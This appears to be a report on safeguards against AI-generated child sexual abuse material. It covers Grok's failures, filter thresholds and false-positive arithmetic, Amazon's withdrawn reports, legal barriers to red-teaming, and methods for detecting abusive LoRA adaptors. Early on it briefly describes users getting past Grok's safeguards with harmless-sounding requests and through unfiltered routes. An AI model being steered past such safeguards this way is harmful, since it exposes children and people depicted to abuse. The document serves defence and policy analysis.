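The companies said that users had deliberately got around their safeguards with harmless-sounding requests. If so, checking the wording was not enough, and the operator needed to judge the photograph, the request and the result together. The technology for a basic output check already existed. To analyse 525,000 of the images, the New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. X could have run a similar check before its account posted each picture, which was especially important because every reply was public as soon as it was posted.

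Some of the failures happened before any user made a request. According to Mondaq, xAI did not complete a privacy impact assessment of its image tool until March 2026, eight months after the tool's launch. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under European law mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM as a low risk. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

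On 8 January, X limited image generation through the account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, DW reported, X said that it had stopped all users, including paying ones, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing through the account. It also blocked the generation of such pictures in places where they are illegal. The non-profit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the images it sampled from late December and 1 January, and in close to 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. But a filter on one route to a model protects little if another route has none, and Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that users could still generate sexual content in private through the separate app and website.

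The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded in June that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked. X had counted 126 posts that it removed after reports from Canadian users, but xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images made in its separate app. Without such a count, a company cannot tell whether a new filter has helped. The regulator recommended that xAI suspend the image generator until it could demonstrate that the safeguards were effective, but the companies refused. The regulator has since called for the power to issue orders and fines.

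In Britain, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share or find through a search. As of October, the case against X was still open and concerned only illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

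### Text and chat

Hash matching and image classifiers cannot check the output of a model that produces only text. A written story also falls outside the American legal definition of child pornography, although other laws may apply to it. OpenAI's rules are broader and forbid sexual stories and role-play involving minors.

Some users upload illegal images and ask a chatbot to describe them. Hash matching and a classifier can block these images at upload, before the model writes anything. Other users ask for sexual stories about children, and the operator then has only text to check. Developers can check that text with OpenAI's moderation tool. In its own products, OpenAI checks requests, runs classifiers that take context into account, monitors accounts and has people review flagged cases. It has published no error rates for this combination.

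Context matters more for text than for images, because an image is complete once the model has generated it, while the meaning of a conversation can change over many messages. A character's age may appear once, near the beginning, and a filter that scores each message separately would not connect it with what follows. A filter that rereads the whole conversation can, but it needs more computation for every message.

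Vocabulary is also a poor guide to intent. A survivor writing about childhood abuse, a therapist summarising a case and a teacher preparing a lesson on online safety may all use the same words as someone seeking prohibited material. A child safety policy should help these people, but a false alarm could stop them from getting an answer or put them under suspicion. Refusing to answer does less damage than closing the account, but a survivor may still feel accused.

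A chat operator also has to consider the user's age. Sexual role-play that would be lawful with an adult user is harmful if the user is a child, even when every character is an adult. An output filter that reads only the model's reply cannot detect this, so the operator has to estimate the user's age from the account or the conversation. The estimate will sometimes be wrong.

Chat products usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. The operator can hold back each passage until a classifier has checked it, which slows the reply, or show the text immediately and remove it if it fails the check, by which time the user may have read part of it. An image generator doesn't face this choice, because users expect to wait for a picture.

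There is also less outside supervision. Ofcom explained in February that the illegal content duties in the Online Safety Act do not apply to a private exchange between one user and a chatbot that neither searches the web nor shares its replies with other users. The Act requires age checks if the chatbot can produce pornography, but it does not otherwise regulate such an exchange.

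## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

Most checks around a generative model have a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before the system acts. The operator chooses the score at which a classifier flags a picture, the distance at which two hashes count as a match, and the number of flags that leads to an account review. The right thresholds depend on the base rate and on what the operator does with a flag.

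### From error rates to precision

Three numbers determine a filter's precision. Call the base rate b, the recall R and the false positive rate F. Out of N images, bN are CSAM, and the filter flags bRN of them. The other (1 − b)N are innocent, and the filter flags (1 − b)FN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Suppose a generator makes 10 million images a day and 1 in 100,000 is abusive. That makes 100 abusive images and 9,999,900 innocent ones. A filter with 90 percent recall flags 90 of the abusive images. If its false positive rate is 0.1 percent, it also flags about 10,000 innocent ones. The filter's precision is then 90 in 10,090, or about 0.9 percent.

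| False positive rate | Abusive images flagged | Innocent images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Recall hardly affects precision here. A filter that caught all 100 abusive images would still have a precision of only 1 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. A buyer needs both figures, because recall determines how much abuse material gets through and the false positive rate determines how much time reviewers spend on innocent pictures.

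The table assumes 90 percent recall at every setting, which makes strict settings look too good. A real classifier usually loses recall as its operator raises the cut-off. If the setting with a false positive rate of 0.001 percent caught only 50 of the 100 abusive images, its precision would be 33 percent.

The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published one for a generator. Some figures exist for messaging and similar services, which a temporary EU law of 2021 allowed to scan for CSAM voluntarily and required to report the results. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects these results for 2023 and 2024. Microsoft identified about 26,000 items of CSAM among the 9.6 billion it processed worldwide in 2024, or one in 370,000. LinkedIn found one among more than 24 million images and videos from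 the EU. Both figures are minimums because they leave out any CSAM the companies missed.

A generator's base rate could be higher, because a user can ask for an abusive image without already having one. The base rate also depends on the checks that come before the output filter. In the example, if a request check stops nine in ten of the requests that would have produced abusive images, only 10 such images a day reach the filter. The filter flags nine of them along with the same 100 innocent ones, and its precision falls from 47 percent to 8 percent. An operator who sees precision drop should therefore find out whether the filter got worse or the earlier checks improved.

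The Commission's report confuses precision with the false positive rate. It cites Thorn's statement that its classifier can reach 99 percent precision, and treats this as equivalent to a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. At 90 percent recall, both figures can be true only if about one image in ten is CSAM. For the example generator, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent gives a precision of 0.9 percent, and 99 percent precision would require a false positive rate of about one in 11 million.

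### Amazon's million reports

In 2025, Amazon scanned data from the public web for known CSAM before training its AI models. It removed everything its tool flagged and reported it all to the CyberTipline, making 1,098,047 reports.

In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Amazon about its reporting. Amazon (2026) replied two weeks later that its staff had since reviewed the detections and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60 percent, were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

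The tool judged almost every picture correctly, even though only about one flag in 250 was right. Amazon states on its child safety page that it scanned "billions of pieces" of public content. If that means two billion, the smallest number the phrase allows, the false positive rate was about 0.05 percent, and if it means ten billion, the rate was about 0.01 percent. Confirmed CSAM made up at most one item in 457,000. To get even half of its flags right, Amazon would have needed a false positive rate of about 0.0002 percent or lower.

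The tool was a hash matcher, a kind of system with a reputation for almost never being wrong. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, a spokesperson said Amazon had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Amazon knew that this produced many false positives, in which the tool counted unrelated pictures as copies of listed ones.

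Amazon has not named the hash, the threshold or the length of the list it used. The loose threshold it described is probably the main cause, but may not be the only one. The test discussed earlier implied a false match rate of 0.05 percent for celebrity portraits against 10 million hashes, even at PhotoDNA's stricter threshold. But most pictures on the web are not portraits, and pictures without people produced no false matches in that test.

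The loose threshold suited the data cleaning, since Amazon lost at most about 0.05 percent of the data it scanned. Amazon's mistake was sending the same unreviewed flags to NCMEC, which said it could not act on reports that lacked even the file or its hash. In Amazon's photo storage service, by contrast, Thorn's Safer software finds hash matches and a person verifies them. Amazon Photos reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

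Companies also have an incentive to report too much, because they have much less to fear from sending a false report than from missing something. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, Stanford researchers had predicted that companies would over-report because of the severe criminal and reputational penalties for missing something.

The reports also misled the public. NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024, and 380,000 of them came from Amazon. News coverage presented the rise as a surge in AI-generated abuse images, but companies could tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form either for an image that a model had made or for an old image in training data. After Bloomberg revealed the source in January 2026, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in a post published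 by the university's Center for Internet and Society that all of Amazon's reports had flagged known CSAM. Her post corrected the mistaken belief that the images were AI-generated, but Amazon's later review found nothing illegal in nearly all the reports. Without the withdrawn reports, NCMEC's AI-related total for 2025 falls from about 1.5 million to about 400,000.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon's staff now review detections from the public web before the company reports them. Amazon also says it has added filters that substantially reduce false positives, but it has not published a new false positive rate.

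### What live services publish

The Commission's report gives error rates for several companies that searched private messages and similar content. Hash matching had far lower error rates at these companies than at Amazon, though each company calculated its rate differently.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Errors counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm | All hash matches |
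| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored and account actions reversed after appeals | All items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action | All flagged cases |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account actions reversed | Appeals |
| Microsoft | None given | None given | | |

Google's figure is the most useful of the five because it is the share of flags that were wrong. In 2024 its reviewers failed to confirm 10 of 1,834 hash matches, a precision of 99.5 percent. Amazon's precision was 0.4 percent. Both companies were matching hashes, so a buyer can learn very little about a system's precision from the name of its technique without also knowing the threshold, the list and the kind of pictures it checks.

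Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) describes the 0.12 percent as an "overturn rate", though Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took it for a false positive rate. Meta acted on about 1.5 million items in 2024. Users appealed about 76,900 of those actions, and Meta reversed about 1,800, or 2.3 percent of the appeals.

The error rate across all 1.5 million decisions depends on the 95 percent that nobody appealed. It was 0.12 percent if those were all correct, and 2.3 percent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true rate is probably between the two, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, though some of them will give up or never see the notice. Meta's reviewers check daily samples of the media its system flags as CSAM. The error rate in those samples would measure precision directly, but Meta's report omits it.

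Appeals also fell, from about 254,500 in 2023 to 76,900 in 2024, while the number of items Meta acted on fell from 3.6 million to 1.5 million. Meta's error rate more than halved as a result, but part of that drop could reflect fewer appeals rather than fewer mistakes.

Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, has the highest rate because it attempts the hardest task, and its figure covers new CSAM and attempts to groom children but not copies of known images. This rate means that moderators acted on 87 percent of the flagged cases in 2024. LinkedIn's 0 percent is not a valid rate because it comes from dividing zero reversals by zero appeals.

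None of these figures is a false positive rate, which requires both the number of false flags and the number of items scanned. Google reported its false flags but not how many items it scanned, while Microsoft reported how many it scanned but said it lacked the data to calculate an error rate. The Commission's report still repeats the one-in-50-billion claim for PhotoDNA. At that rate, the ten unconfirmed matches Google reported would correspond to 500 billion scanned images. Google may use other hashes and thresholds, so this doesn't refute the claim about PhotoDNA, but the companies' data don't support it.

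Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows how much the choice of denominator matters. About one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted was wrongly removed. Users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so even one in 1,000 would be hundreds of millions of mistakes. These figures cover all of Meta's rules, of which CSAM is only a small part. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. An operator who measures a filter only once, before launch, would miss such a fault.

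Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning private messages, cites much higher error rates of 50 to 75 percent in *Chat control evaluation report*. He attributes them to the German police and a former European commissioner but does not explain what they count. If they are the share of reports that turn out not to involve a crime, they include more than software errors. Swedish authorities told the Commission that some reports describe conduct that is legal in Sweden, so police can reject a report even when the detection tool correctly identified a listed image. Such a report still matters to the person reported, but a better classifier would not prevent it.

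Some errors become known only when the recipient of the reports complains. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC objected in 2026 that Meta had failed to address false positives from its "adult classifier", a tool that assesses users. A company that judges its accuracy by appeals alone would miss such errors.

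### Why Apple wanted 30 matches

An operator can reduce false accusations by requiring several flags before it acts against an account. Apple included such a rule in its abandoned plan to check photos uploaded to iCloud. The plan had two thresholds that are easy to confuse. One determined whether a photo matched a listed image. The other, which Apple called the match threshold, was the number of matching photos an account needed before Apple could look at any of them.

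Apple (2021) explained how it set its threshold of about 30 matches. It compared 100 million innocent photographs with hashes of NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, which is 33 times higher, though Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. It then chose a threshold that kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, even for a photo library larger than any that existed.

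The effect is easiest to see with a much less accurate hash. Suppose an innocent user has 10,000 photographs and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, so the user can expect one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly k false matches is about 1 / (e × k!), where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Because k! grows so fast, the chance of exactly 30 false matches is only about 1 in 7 × 10³².

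| Matches required | Chance that the innocent account reaches it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million |
| 30 | about 10⁻³³ |

If errors were independent, Apple's plan would have been extremely safe for users. At Apple's assumed false match rate of one in a million, a library with no abuse material would need nearly six million photographs before its chance of reaching 30 matches rose to one in a trillion.

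False matches within an account are probably not independent, because people often take many nearly identical pictures in a row. If one of these falsely matches a listed image, the others may well match it too. Suppose an account's 10,000 photographs consist of about 333 bursts of 30 shots, and each burst has a 1 in 10,000 chance that all its shots match and otherwise none do. The chance of reaching 30 false matches is then about 3 percent, compared with about 10⁻³³ if the photographs matched independently, although the error rate for a single photograph is the same. An operator can limit this effect by counting how many different listed images an account has matched instead of how many of its photographs matched.

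False match rates also vary from one person's photographs to another's. Open Privacy, in a critique of Apple's parameters, notes that Apple did not describe its 100 million test photographs and that its hash, NeuralHash, may not treat all kinds of images alike. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 accidental matches among the portraits they tested, which suggests that about 0.06 percent of similar portraits would falsely match a list of a million hashes. A user with 10,000 such portraits would expect six false matches and have about a three in a trillion chance of reaching the threshold of 30. Against a list of 10 million hashes, the same user would expect about 60 and would almost certainly cross it.

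Like the earlier estimates for PhotoDNA, these are probably too high, and Apple measured a far lower rate when it tested against real hashes. But a low average over 100 million photographs does not rule out a much higher rate for a small group of users, the people an account threshold is meant to protect.

Apple also planned to check the matches with a second, independent hash between the threshold and the human review, according to the technology blog Educated Guesswork. A different hash would probably not make all the same errors, so this step offers some protection when the first hash's errors come in groups.

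With a threshold of 30, Apple would also have missed a user who stored 29 known abuse images, because its encryption would have prevented it from reading or counting matches below the threshold.

The operator of an image generator cannot simply reuse Apple's threshold of 30 flags. The generator's flags come mainly from classifiers, which make errors far more often than the hash matching Apple measured. These errors also cluster more, because users tend to make many pictures of one kind. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, an innocent user who makes 1,000 images can expect one false flag, while one who makes 50,000 can expect 50 and will almost certainly pass 30. The operator should therefore consider the number of flags relative to the number of images the user has made.

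### Letting the consequence set the threshold

The precision a detector needs depends on what the operator does with the images it flags. Suppose an image has probability p of being CSAM, and let A be the harm of acting against an innocent image and M the harm of failing to act against an abusive one. Acting does less expected harm than doing nothing when pM > (1 − p)A, or equivalently when p > A / (A + M).

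If an operator considers releasing an abusive image 1,000 times worse than withholding an innocent one, it should withhold any image with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being CSAM. If it considers falsely reporting a person ten times worse than missing a report, it should report only when it is at least 91 percent sure. These ratios are moral judgements, and people will disagree about them, but an operator that uses a single cut-off for both actions is in effect applying the same ratio to both.

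| Action | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold an image | A user, who has to try again | One flag at a loose cut-off |
| Ask for human review | A reviewer, and a user whose picture a stranger sees | One flag at a stricter cut-off, or several weaker flags |
| Close an account | A user, who may lose work and contacts | Images that a reviewer has confirmed |
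| Report a person | Someone whom the police may investigate | A confirmed image and information linking it to that person |

Google's *What is CSAM?* describes a similar approach, in which specialist reviewers confirm the new material that the company's classifiers find. The Commission's report describes audits of companies' hash matches.

The operator of the example generator could apply two cut-offs to the same classifier score, a looser one for withholding images and a stricter one for sending them to reviewers. With 90 percent recall and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the looser cut-off withholds about 10,090 images a day, including one in every 1,000 innocent images. Reviewing all the withheld images at half a minute each would take 84 hours a day. If the stricter cut-off catches 50 of the 100 abusive images and has a false positive rate of 0.001 percent, reviewers see 150 images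 a day, and one in three is CSAM. Reviewing those takes 75 minutes.

This leaves 40 abusive images a day that the system withholds but nobody reviews, so the operator does not learn who asked for them. Some of these users will try again, so the operator can also send an account for review when the looser cut-off has withheld an unusually high share of its images. Reviewers would then spend part of their time on hospital illustrators and others whose images were flagged for innocent reasons.

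## Testing a filter when the test images are illegal

An operator can count its filter's false alarms on harmless pictures, but it needs abuse images to measure recall, the share of such images that the filter catches. Making or possessing them is a crime in the United States, and federal law has no exception for safety tests. A developer can test a filter for racist cartoons by generating thousands of them and counting how many get past, but it cannot legally run the same test with CSAM.

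*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, summarises what different groups in the US may do.

| | Hold CSAM | Use its hashes | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Hotlines such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

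Only the police are allowed to generate CSAM, and Kale and colleagues note that police forces may lack the budget or expertise to test AI models. NCMEC's analysts are allowed to classify an image but not to generate one with a model. The exceptions for developers are narrow. For example, the law may let a company compute embeddings of CSAM it finds on its own platform and train a detector on them.

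Testers can't be sure in advance which law they risk breaking. Different statutes cover images of identifiable children and wholly synthetic images, and no one knows which kind a model will generate until it has done so.

Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, have nevertheless promised to do this testing. According to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), they signed up in 2024 to Thorn's safety principles for AI developers, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few of them publicly discuss what they do. Kale and colleagues found that developers report either testing harmless substitutes or avoiding such tests altogether. Thorn limits its red-teaming too. David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer there, told Mithani that his team would do more if it were clear which parts were legally risky.

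### The case for a safe harbour

In July 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn and her colleagues at Stanford recommended that Congress create a safe harbour, a law protecting companies from prosecution when they test their models for CSAM. Pfefferkorn argues that the public benefits if the large companies can make their models as safe as possible, because tens of millions of people use them every day. The companies' testers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while people who want to misuse the models do not limit themselves.

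She would prefer a short, tightly drafted statute. The Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. It adopted a similar policy in 2022 for security researchers who might otherwise have faced charges under the federal computer crime law. The president could also issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one, and neither would bind state prosecutors. A company might negotiate a private agreement with the department, but few others would benefit.

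The main worry about a safe harbour is that someone who wants abuse images could pose as a safety tester. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would exclude most impostors, but also independent researchers unless the company agreed to hire them, and a company with a weak filter has little reason to hire them.

A second difficulty is that successful tests create new illegal images, some of which may resemble real children. Somebody has to label those images, store them securely and destroy them. Kale and colleagues list trauma among testers as one reason ordinary safety methods fit this subject badly. Immunity from prosecution would not solve these problems, so a good statute would also need rules on storage, deletion and staff welfare.

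Politics is another obstacle to a safe harbour. Pfefferkorn has encountered the objection in Congress that it would help large technology companies that deserve to be punished. She points to the REPORT Act as a model, because it was short and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

Arkansas and some other states have exempted adversarial testing from their laws on possessing CSAM, but these exemptions don't protect against federal charges. In September 2025 Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers. That was still true in July 2026, when Kale and colleagues were asking policymakers to let vetted institutions carry out limited, secure tests. Their proposal differs from Pfefferkorn's in who would do the testing. A few approved institutions would be easier to supervise than every company's own staff, but a developer would have to wait for an outside body to test its filter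 after each change.

### Authorised testers in Britain

Britain has chosen to let ministers approve testers. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025 justifies this on the grounds that companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI model could produce CSAM, or faced significant legal risk if they tried, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

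Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making and possessing indecent photographs of children. Testers could examine whether somebody had built or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, and whether an ordinary tool, such as a commercial image generator, could be used to produce it. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, impose fees and create fines for testers who break the conditions. Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise or remove individual testers without another vote.

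This scheme deals with impostors better than a general immunity would, because nobody is protected without the government's approval. But it has no effect until ministers make regulations. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, only gives them the power to do so. They do not appear to have used it yet, so for now a British developer that generated CSAM in a test could not rely on the new defence.

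Testing will also be voluntary, since section 111 does not oblige a developer to test its model or let anyone else do so. When the government announced the plan, it said that technology companies and child safety charities could become "authorised testers", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The charity has a point, since the companies most likely to volunteer are those that already take the problem seriously.

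Even an authorised tester will need many attempts to show that a filter works well. If each request independently has a chance r of getting a prohibited picture to the user, the probability that no such picture gets through in n requests is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives r ≈ 3/n, which is roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible if none gets through.

| Test requests, none successful | Failure rate still plausible | Prohibited pictures per million such requests |
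|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The last column applies only to requests like those in the test, so a clean run provides little evidence about requests the testers did not think of.

Under the Act, it will also be illegal to make or adapt a program, file or service for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. The maximum sentence will be five years in prison. Existing law covers the images, but not the models that offenders have optimised to produce them. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models specifically to produce such images. There are defences for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom.

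According to the official text of the Act, this offence was not in force in late August 2026. Powell's *MOJ circular* summarises a Ministry of Justice notice of 9 November that announced the start of several other offences in the Act but not this one, so it is probably still not in force.

### The European ban

A weak filter can now make an image generator illegal in the European Union. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains Article 5(1)(bb) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers two situations. One is a system specifically intended to generate or manipulate CSAM. The other is a system with a different purpose that can still produce it, provided that:

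- CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome,
- it can occur without significant technical modification, and
- the provider has no adequate safeguards to prevent it.

The ban also covers anyone who intentionally uses an AI system to make such material. It applies in all 27 member states and can apply to providers outside the EU that put their systems on the EU market.

For a general image generator, most cases will probably depend on whether the safeguards were adequate. Models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a provider whose model can depict both children and sexual content would struggle to argue that CSAM was unforeseeable. "Reproducible" is harder to interpret. If one request in 100 succeeds, a persistent user will probably get a prohibited picture eventually unless the provider suspends the account first. An authority would therefore have to judge the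 request check, the output filter and the account rules together. INHOPE's description includes no numerical standard for adequacy, such as a minimum recall.

A failure like Grok's would raise these questions wherever the pictures met the legal definition of CSAM.

The condition on technical modification matters most for open-weight models. If someone retrains such a model on abuse images, the original developer can argue that the modification was significant. The person who supplies the new version may then be providing a system intended to make CSAM. It is less clear whether running the model without its developer's filter would also count as significant modification. If it does not, a developer would need safeguards that are part of the model itself.

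A provider also needs evidence that its safeguards are adequate, and the most direct evidence comes from tests that criminal law may forbid. INHOPE notes that national law can recognise a limited "without right" defence, which may cover authorised testing. Although the ban is uniform across the EU, testing may therefore be allowed in some countries and not in others. A provider in a country without an authorisation scheme would have to rely on indirect tests. In June 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on revised criminal rules that cover AI systems designed or adapted to produce CSAM, but these still need formal adoption and then national legislation.

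### Testing on material that others hold

A company can ask an organisation that lawfully holds CSAM to help test its classifier, as OpenAI did with NCMEC. Such a test measures recall on real abuse images, which no other lawful substitute does.

Testing through a hotline measures recall only on the images in the hotline's collection. Kale and colleagues explain that hotlines can give other institutions limited, secure access to CSAM but cannot assess what a generative model is able to produce. A hotline can report that a classifier caught 90 percent of its confirmed images, but it can't generate a thousand new ones with the company's latest model and run the classifier on those. The closest available substitute is images that analysts have confirmed as AI-generated. These may come from older or very different generators, so good results on them suggest but don't prove that the classifier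 will work on the company's own outputs.

These tests are also slow. Engineers can normally change and retest a model several times a day. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, Rust-Smith says, his engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material. A company that updates its generator every few weeks could easily release a new version before the results for the old one arrive.

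### Harmless stand-ins

Other tests avoid illegal material by examining its components separately. Thorn's rule of thumb is that a model able to depict a child and a nude adult should be presumed able to combine them. A developer can lawfully check for both abilities, and if it finds them, it should assume that the model needs strong safeguards.

Kale and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this rule on harmless features. They trained image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people wearing glasses, but no picture showed both. The models could still generate blonde people wearing glasses if the training data exceeded a certain amount. The result supports Thorn's rule, but the components of CSAM may be easier or harder to combine than hair and glasses.

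If the model lacks one of the components, the conclusion is weaker. Mithani notes that it is unclear whether removing both abilities would fully stop a model from generating CSAM, and in the earlier experiment, filtering out 94 percent of child images had little effect.

Component tests can also put limits on a filter's recall. Suppose a filter combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, and they have the miss rates used earlier, 5 and 10 percent, on lawful test pictures. The filter misses 10 percent if the age estimator also fails on every picture the nudity detector misses, and 15 percent if the two never fail on the same picture, so its miss rate must lie between these figures. These limits hold only if the detectors do as well on abuse images as on the lawful ones, which the developer cannot check. An age estimator tested on clothed children in family photographs may do worse on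 other kinds of picture.

Stand-ins are better at testing whether the safeguards are connected properly. An operator can temporarily add a harmless category, such as pictures of red umbrellas, to its list of prohibited content and request those pictures through every app, website and developer interface. It can then check whether each route applies the output filter, whether the user ever sees the picture and whether repeated attempts trigger an account review. It can test hash matching in the same way by adding the hash of a harmless picture to its own copy of the list. These tests can reveal a route with no filter, which even a classifier with perfect recall could not make up for, but they do not measure the classifier's recall on CSAM.

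### Judging a model without producing an image

In July 2026, MIT announced a way to audit a model without having it generate an image (WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, describe the method in *Evaluation without Generation*.

The method examines adaptors, small files that adjust an open-weight image model for a particular task. People make them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of extra training that takes little compute. Most have innocent uses, such as imitating watercolour paintings, but offenders have trained some to produce CSAM. Users share adaptors on platforms that host AI models, and one platform has reported hundreds of thousands of new ones in a single month. Platforms want to find the abusive ones before anybody downloads them, but in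 the US they cannot lawfully run the adaptors to check.

The image models in question start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. The researchers attach an adaptor to its base model and feed in random noise with no written request. At each step they record activations, the numbers that the model computes internally, and they never turn the result into a picture. They repeat this with 1,024 samples of noise and take the average:

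fingerprint = (1 / mT) × the sum of H(t, j) over all steps t and samples j

Here H(t, j) is the list of activations at step t for noise sample j, T is the number of steps and m is the number of samples. Each adaptor's fingerprint is thus a list of numbers of the same length. The researchers train a classifier on the fingerprints of adaptors whose training data they know, to predict whether a new adaptor was trained directly on harmful material. They call the technique Gaussian probing, after the distribution of the noise.

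The fingerprint measures the effect of an adaptor's parameters, which inspecting them directly does not. If an adaptor changes the model's parameters by a small amount Δ, the activations change by roughly J × Δ, where J describes how sensitive the activations are to each parameter. A parameter change that barely affects the model's computation therefore barely affects the fingerprint. Comparing raw parameters gives that change as much weight as any other, and can pick up traces of how somebody trained the adaptor instead of what it learned.

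The researchers first tested the method on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, after using Thorn's Safer software to remove any CSAM from the data. They varied the training settings at random so the classifier couldn't rely on them, and they used three base models with between 860 million and 12 billion parameters. In the most demanding test, they kept one dataset out of the classifier's training and checked whether it still classified adaptors made from that dataset correctly. Gaussian probing performed well, but a classifier working from raw parameters did better on some base models. The researchers attribute this to raw parameters revealing which dataset an adaptor came from, a clue that may not help with adaptors made from other data.

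They then tested adaptors from public platforms, and CSAM adaptors that they reached through organisations with legal authority to hold them. WebWire reports that the method was 100 percent accurate in identifying models adapted to generate CSAM. The strength of that result depends on how many adaptors they tested. By the same 3/n rule, a perfect score on 30 of them would be compatible with missing 10 percent, and on 300 with missing 1 percent.

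False alarms matter too, because abusive adaptors are presumably rare among uploads. If a platform received 300,000 adaptors a month and the method wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it would flag about 300 harmless uploads each month. A reviewer can look at a flagged image and correct a mistake, but can't lawfully run a flagged adaptor to see what it makes. The platform would have to decide from the adaptor's description and the uploader's history, or refer it to the police.

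According to the announcement, the method determines whether a model can produce CSAM, but the paper's claim is narrower. Suriyakumar and colleagues limit it to adaptors trained directly on the harmful category, and they acknowledge that a model can acquire the ability in other ways. A pass therefore does not prove that an adaptor is safe. A general-purpose generator may also be able to produce CSAM without specialised training, by combining ordinary concepts, so the method would not show whether the generator's output filter works.

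*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows that a platform may not need to run the model at all. Its method uses the direction in which an adaptor changes its base model most strongly as the adaptor's fingerprint. As a harmless substitute for CSAM, the researchers tested whether the fingerprint revealed the age of the people in an adaptor's training pictures, and found that it did. The method also worked on other base models and made no prediction for unrelated harmless adaptors. Other researchers can repeat this work without handling illegal material. But the result is about age, and only a test on real CSAM adaptors, like those the MIT team had access to, could confirm that the method works on them.

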